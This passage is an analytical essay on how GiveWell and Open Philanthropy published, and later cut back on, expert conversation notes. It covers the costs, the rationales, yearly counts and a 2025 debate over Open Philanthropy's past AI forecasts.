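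In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Chalmers, May 20, 2016* (2016), the philosopher David Chalmers says it is easier to argue that a feature is sufficient for consciousness than that it is necessary. Apes lack human language, for example, but this does little to show that they are not conscious, because language is probably not necessary for consciousness. Chalmers therefore thought that arguments for consciousness in particular animals would be somewhat stronger than arguments against it. The note also includes a long explanation of consciousness, introduced with the words "Some context for the reader" to show that it is not simply a record of the conversation.

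### Tracing one claim

In the report, Muehlhauser assumes that physical processes fully explain consciousness and that it depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. He thinks these assumptions make some common arguments for panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious, less plausible. In footnote 57, he adds that this may not apply to Brian Tomasik's version, which he describes as "an uninformative special case of pan-everythingism about everything", and cites the notes from their conversation.

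Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016* (2016) has almost the same phrase, correctly attributes it to Muehlhauser, and explains what he meant. Tomasik thought of consciousness as a concept that everything, including electrons, fits at least slightly. Muehlhauser objected that by the same reasoning an electron would be slightly a piece of furniture, which is not a useful way to talk or to decide what to care about.

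Tomasik agreed that people do not normally talk this way, but thought tiny degrees could matter when the numbers are huge. There are about 10<sup>80</sup> electrons in the universe. If each deserved more than 10<sup>-80</sup> times as much concern as one person, together they would deserve more concern than that person. Tomasik did not give an estimate, and he disliked the idea that suffering in fundamental physics might outweigh everything else. In practice, he gave some weight to several moral theories.

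So the claim passes the check, and a reader who follows the footnote can also read Tomasik's side of the argument. But the note links to the full report, which *New Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (Muehlhauser 2017) announced on 6 June 2017, so Open Philanthropy probably finished or revised the note about eight months after the conversation. Tomasik also commented on drafts of the report, so he had a separate chance to object to how Muehlhauser described his view.

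The report's probabilities of consciousness are much harder to trace. On Open Philanthropy's page, Muehlhauser gives rainbow trout a 60% chance of being conscious, common fruit flies 10% and Gazami crabs 7%. He began with intuition, then looked for factors that seemed to influence him, such as an animal's number of neurons and its evolutionary distance from humans, but he did not combine them with a formula. He also warns that he does not argue for these probabilities in the report, so even a reader who checked all ten notes could not work out why trout got 60% rather than 40%.

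## What the practice cost and returned, and why it declined

Neither GiveWell nor Open Philanthropy seems to have published the cost of a single conversation note. Their figures cover all their public writing, including charity reviews, grant pages and blog posts, and notes were probably among the cheaper parts. Both organisations cut back on notes anyway, seven years apart and for different reasons.

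### What GiveWell thought it gained

In his 2013 interview with Muehlhauser, Karnofsky guessed that writing took "maybe half" of GiveWell's research time. In some sense, he said, GiveWell could learn twice as much if it did not need to share what it learned. But he also thought that writing improved the research. GiveWell used to wait until an investigation felt finished before writing it up. While writing, staff remembered issues they had lost sight of, and they often had to reopen the investigation. They therefore began to write while they researched. New employees could also read the old material, so GiveWell lost less of what it knew.

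Karnofsky added that he would want to spend almost as much time on clear write-ups even if no outsider ever saw them. If so, publishing accounted for far less than half of the research time. For example, if GiveWell spent 50 of every 100 research hours on writing and would have spent 45 of those for its own benefit anyway, publishing added five hours.

In 2014 Karnofsky described drawbacks that are harder to measure in hours. A careless page could damage GiveWell's reputation. When GiveWell wrote honestly about its own results, it usually had to discuss how well a charity had done. Some drafts led to weeks or months of negotiation with the charity. A charity under review could withdraw after seeing a draft, and GiveWell would then publish only that the charity had declined to take part.

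These delays concerned write-ups, in which GiveWell gave its own opinion of a charity. Conversation notes usually leave less to negotiate.

Karnofsky still thought the benefits outweighed the costs. Charities often corrected GiveWell on key points while discussing a draft, and public explanations made GiveWell more credible. He expected the work to become much easier if other funders did the same, because charities would then know what to expect. But he gave no figures for any of these benefits, so readers could not check whether they were larger than the costs.

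### Why Open Philanthropy retreated in 2016

Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, announced that Open Philanthropy would no longer try to explain every decision and had stopped writing in detail about every grant, though it would still publish much more than other funders. He thought near-complete disclosure still suited GiveWell, which asks the public to act on its recommendations. Open Philanthropy worked mainly for Good Ventures and could make a grant without first convincing the public.

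Open Philanthropy's reasons for grants had also become harder to explain, because it now relied more on specialist staff and outside advisers. Karnofsky had spent more than 70 hours, nearly two working weeks, on two blog posts about AI risk that year. Other people had helped, and the posts still gave only a broad outline of the argument. But the posts had to justify a whole area of grantmaking, so we can infer little from them about how long a note took.

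Few outsiders had useful criticisms, since they could not see the full case. Karnofsky got most of his useful feedback from people who already knew the subject well. He also worried about controversy. Opponents of a policy grant could use a detailed page to work out what the grantee would do next. Work on AI risk could look alarmist to some people and overconfident about technology to others.

A change in procedure also contributed to the decline. Programme officers had previously written a single document that recommended a grant to their colleagues and explained it to the public. By 2016 they wrote only for colleagues, and other staff prepared the public version. Karnofsky thought this was more efficient overall, but the public page no longer helped anyone at Open Philanthropy think, so it had lost one of the main benefits he described in 2013. This is probably his most convincing reason,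 since it explains why the same page could be worth writing in 2013 but not in 2016.

It is less convincing for conversation notes, since staff who interview an expert usually need some record of the conversation anyway.

Open Philanthropy kept publishing notes when the interviewee was comfortable with it and the conversation was interesting or helped to explain its thinking. Karnofsky expected most of these notes to come from investigations of a particular question through a few conversations. Programme officers seldom published notes from conversations with close contacts. Those conversations were sometimes sensitive and relied on a lot of shared background.

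This rule protects relationships but skews the record, because readers should expect fewer notes from the people who influenced Open Philanthropy most. In one of his 2016 posts on AI, Karnofsky named Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt as the technical advisers he had spoken to most. All three were close friends, and he warned that they were fairly junior and did not represent AI researchers in general. Notes from an August 2015 conversation with Steinhardt are available, however.

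Removing the interviewee's name can help with some sensitive conversations. Open Philanthropy did this in April 2015 for a scientist with 18 years' experience in tissue engineering. However, readers then cannot judge the expert's record or interests for themselves.

### How many notes there were

The public indexes allow a rough count for GiveWell up to 2020 and for Open Philanthropy from March 2015 to August 2017. The figures are minimums, arranged by conversation date. GiveWell's figures include notes from site visits.

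| Year | GiveWell | Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 11 | |
| 2010 | 26 | |
| 2011 | 32 | |
| 2012 | 80 | |
| 2013 | 69 | |
| 2014 | 84 | |
| 2015 | 59 | 52 (March to December) |
| 2016 | 58 | 51 |
| 2017 | 64 | 22 (January to August) |
| 2018 | 53 | |
| 2019 | 64 | |
| 2020 | 72 | |

Adding the two columns together would count some notes twice, such as those from a June 2015 conversation with David Bier, an immigration policy analyst, which are on both lists. GiveWell had also moved other notes from the shared project off its index, so its figures for the middle years undercount the notes its staff wrote.

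GiveWell's total number of notes for 2020 was the highest since 2014, so the practice did not fade gradually and the decline must have come later. The index stops in March 2021, so it cannot show when.

The decline began sooner at Open Philanthropy. Its column in the table is based on *Research & Updates*, a dated list of its publications, which includes at least 35 notes from January to August 2016 and at least 22 from the same months of 2017. The drop was sharper for AI risk. Open Philanthropy published ten notes on the subject between April 2015 and May 2016, three of them from conversations with Peter Eckersley of the Electronic Frontier Foundation. None of the titled entries on AI from the following 15 months is a conversation note. Karnofsky's worries about controversy and close contacts could explain this. Another possible explanation is that Open Philanthropy had finished its first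 investigation of the field and had fewer basic questions to ask.

Some of the remaining notes were closer to progress reports than to expert advice. In Open Philanthropy's *Todd Moss, Chief Operating Officer and Head Fellow, and Kathy Smith* (2016), two staff members of the Center for Global Development describe what they had done with a $3 million grant. Such a note can be useful when the funder no longer writes about every grant, but it is the recipients' own account of their work.

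A yearly count of Open Philanthropy's conversation notes is not possible after August 2017. It listed two notes under AI risk in January 2019 and one with the neuroscientist Won Mok Shim that August. None of its titled entries from October 2021 to April 2024 is a conversation note. More than a dozen are podcast episodes, mostly interviews with its own staff. Readers could still learn what the staff thought, but much less about what experts had told them.

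### GiveWell's reason in 2023

In October 2023, GiveWell announced that it would publish fewer notes. It explained that it now published more pages on individual grants and on the programmes it had assessed, so notes had become less important for showing what it believed and why. It did not mention controversy, unhelpful comments or the time notes took.

GiveWell's later publications fit this explanation. As of early September 2025, 24 of the last 30 announcements on its mailing list for new material were about individual grants, and none announced a conversation note. GiveWell can be slow to publish grant pages, though. It made a $17.5 million grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of Congo in June 2023 and published the page about it two years later.

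A grant page also replaces only part of what a note does. It explains GiveWell's decision better than a note, because it puts the expert's remarks beside the other evidence. But GiveWell planned to keep citing its conversations on these pages, and readers cannot check a citation to a call if the note is not published.

### Coefficient Giving's account in 2025

Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that in its early years the organisation published notes from nearly every conversation with experts and even wrote about the possible downsides of people it had just hired. This radical transparency "didn't scale well" as the organisation grew. The writer, its first communications director, joined in 2024, years after most of the changes described.

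The explanation is plausible because every note needs its own approval, so the work grows with the number of conversations. But growth alone does not force an organisation to stop publishing notes. GiveWell still produced at least 72 notes from 2020, and an organisation can publish a fixed number each year and accept that they cover a smaller share of its calls.

At the same time, Coefficient Giving also replaced its central grants database with a separate set of featured grants for each fund. In 2016 Karnofsky had listed the database among the things Open Philanthropy would maintain when it stopped writing about every grant.

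The new name also reflects its work with donors other than Good Ventures. For example, about a dozen partners have contributed more than $125 million to its fund for reducing lead poisoning. Karnofsky's reasoning in 2016 implies that an organisation has more reason to show its evidence when it asks other people for money. Large donors can probably ask for the evidence privately, but other readers cannot.

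### Whether few comments meant little value

In early 2017, Karnofsky wrote a longer account of why he had changed his mind about public discussion. Ten years earlier, he had accused large foundations of "mind-blowing arrogance" for keeping their reasoning secret. He believed then that useful knowledge was widely spread and that nobody could predict who would have it. After nearly a decade of publishing, he could hardly think of a comment from an unexpected person that had raised something new and changed GiveWell's or Open Philanthropy's views. The valuable criticism came from a few well-informed people, who tended to know the staff in some other way.

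Karnofsky also considered the less flattering possibility that he had valued openness when he was an outsider who needed information, and valued it less once he could get it privately. He thought this was part of the reason, though not the most important part.

One reader, Vipul Naik, replied that Karnofsky had tested only one style of openness. He compared it to running a few projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The owner learns how often strangers fix bugs in those projects, but not whether sharing code is worthwhile in general. GiveWell had mostly published long explanations and, in Naik's view, made little use of other methods, such as releasing data that people could plug into their own analyses. Karnofsky answered that he had only described his own experience. This is fair, but it means other organisations should not treat his experience as a general result.

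Another reader suggested that public writing creates the insiders whose criticism Karnofsky valued. In this reader's account, people read the website, become interested and get in touch, but nobody then counts their advice as a benefit of publishing. Karnofsky agreed that this sometimes happened, but he thought it required only enough writing to attract the right people, not an explanation of every decision.

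Naik also counted comments on eight blog posts. The four he considered specific had 7 to 27 comments each, and the four he considered vague had 1 to 8. He picked the posts himself, so this is weak evidence. Someone else objected that flawed or controversial posts attract comments, while solid ones leave readers with little to add.

The same objection applies even more to conversation notes. A reader who follows a footnote and finds that the notes support the claim has no reason to write to anyone. So we would expect a lack of comments whether nobody opened the notes or people opened them and were satisfied. Page views or clicks on footnotes would help to tell these two cases apart, but Karnofsky did not give figures for either in 2016 or 2017.

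The replies to his 2017 post offer a little direct evidence. One reader thought Open Philanthropy's work had saved months of research. Another started with its conversations and short reviews whenever looking into a new area, and a third had found the conversations about biological risks very valuable. Three readers are not many, and people who found the notes useless were unlikely to reply. But these readers had apparently used the notes for years without Open Philanthropy seeing any benefit from it.

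Another reply explained that as an organisation becomes more expert, it learns less from strangers but has more to teach them. In 2016 Karnofsky had written that Open Philanthropy shared information mainly to help others learn faster. By that standard, the number of useful comments it received was the wrong measure of the benefit of sharing.

### What the record could settle later

In December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky started an online argument about what Open Philanthropy had believed about AI before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. He thought two mistaken views had determined its funding: that human-level AI was probably more than 30 years away, and that the chance of AI ruining humanity's future was below 10%. His main examples were a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, with a median date of around 2050, and a report by Joe Carlsmith, in which he estimated the risk at about 5%. Yudkowsky asked whether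 people who expected AI sooner, or feared it more, had ever controlled substantial funding or received Open Philanthropy's public backing.

Participants used the published record to settle some smaller points. One quoted Cotra's definition of "transformative AI", software with at least as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra took this to mean a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, so her date is not directly comparable with other people's dates for human-level AI. Another participant quoted Karnofsky's 2016 comments on deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, and found them prescient.

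Publication dates were a poor guide to when staff came to believe something. Open Philanthropy released Tom Davidson's report on how fast AI might improve about two months after ChatGPT. Someone who worked on the report recalled that its basic argument was in place by December 2021, and that the following year went into new features, feedback and checks. A conversation note is a better guide because it normally carries the date of the conversation.

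Much of the other evidence came from memory, including two accounts that outsiders cannot check. In the first, a participant recalled that many of the staff had put the risk above 10% and expected powerful AI within 30 years. This person thought most of the AI safety funding had gone to work aimed at such cases. In the second, another participant remembered about two people close to Open Philanthropy giving a confidential talk in 2018. The speakers took seriously the possibility that AI would arrive early, but did not want this known in case it drew others into the field without making them worry about the risk.

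Yudkowsky's own account is no easier to check. He remembered Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports represented the views on which MIRI's funding would depend. But anyone can look up what Karnofsky told him about funding in January 2014, because they published the transcript.

When Coefficient Giving collected its staff's writings on AI in October 2024, it said that it had no institutional view on the subject and that its programme staff often disagreed. This fits what the participants remembered, but does not show whose views decided the grants.

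More conversation notes would have helped only a little. A note from the 2018 talk could have shown what people close to Open Philanthropy believed and when, but not what the staff did with the advice. Open Philanthropy also seldom published conversations with such close contacts. Yudkowsky had already made clear that evidence of disagreement inside the organisation would not change his mind, because he wanted to know who controlled the money. Detailed grant write-ups would have been better evidence of that, especially if they had included the dates and probabilities behind each decision.
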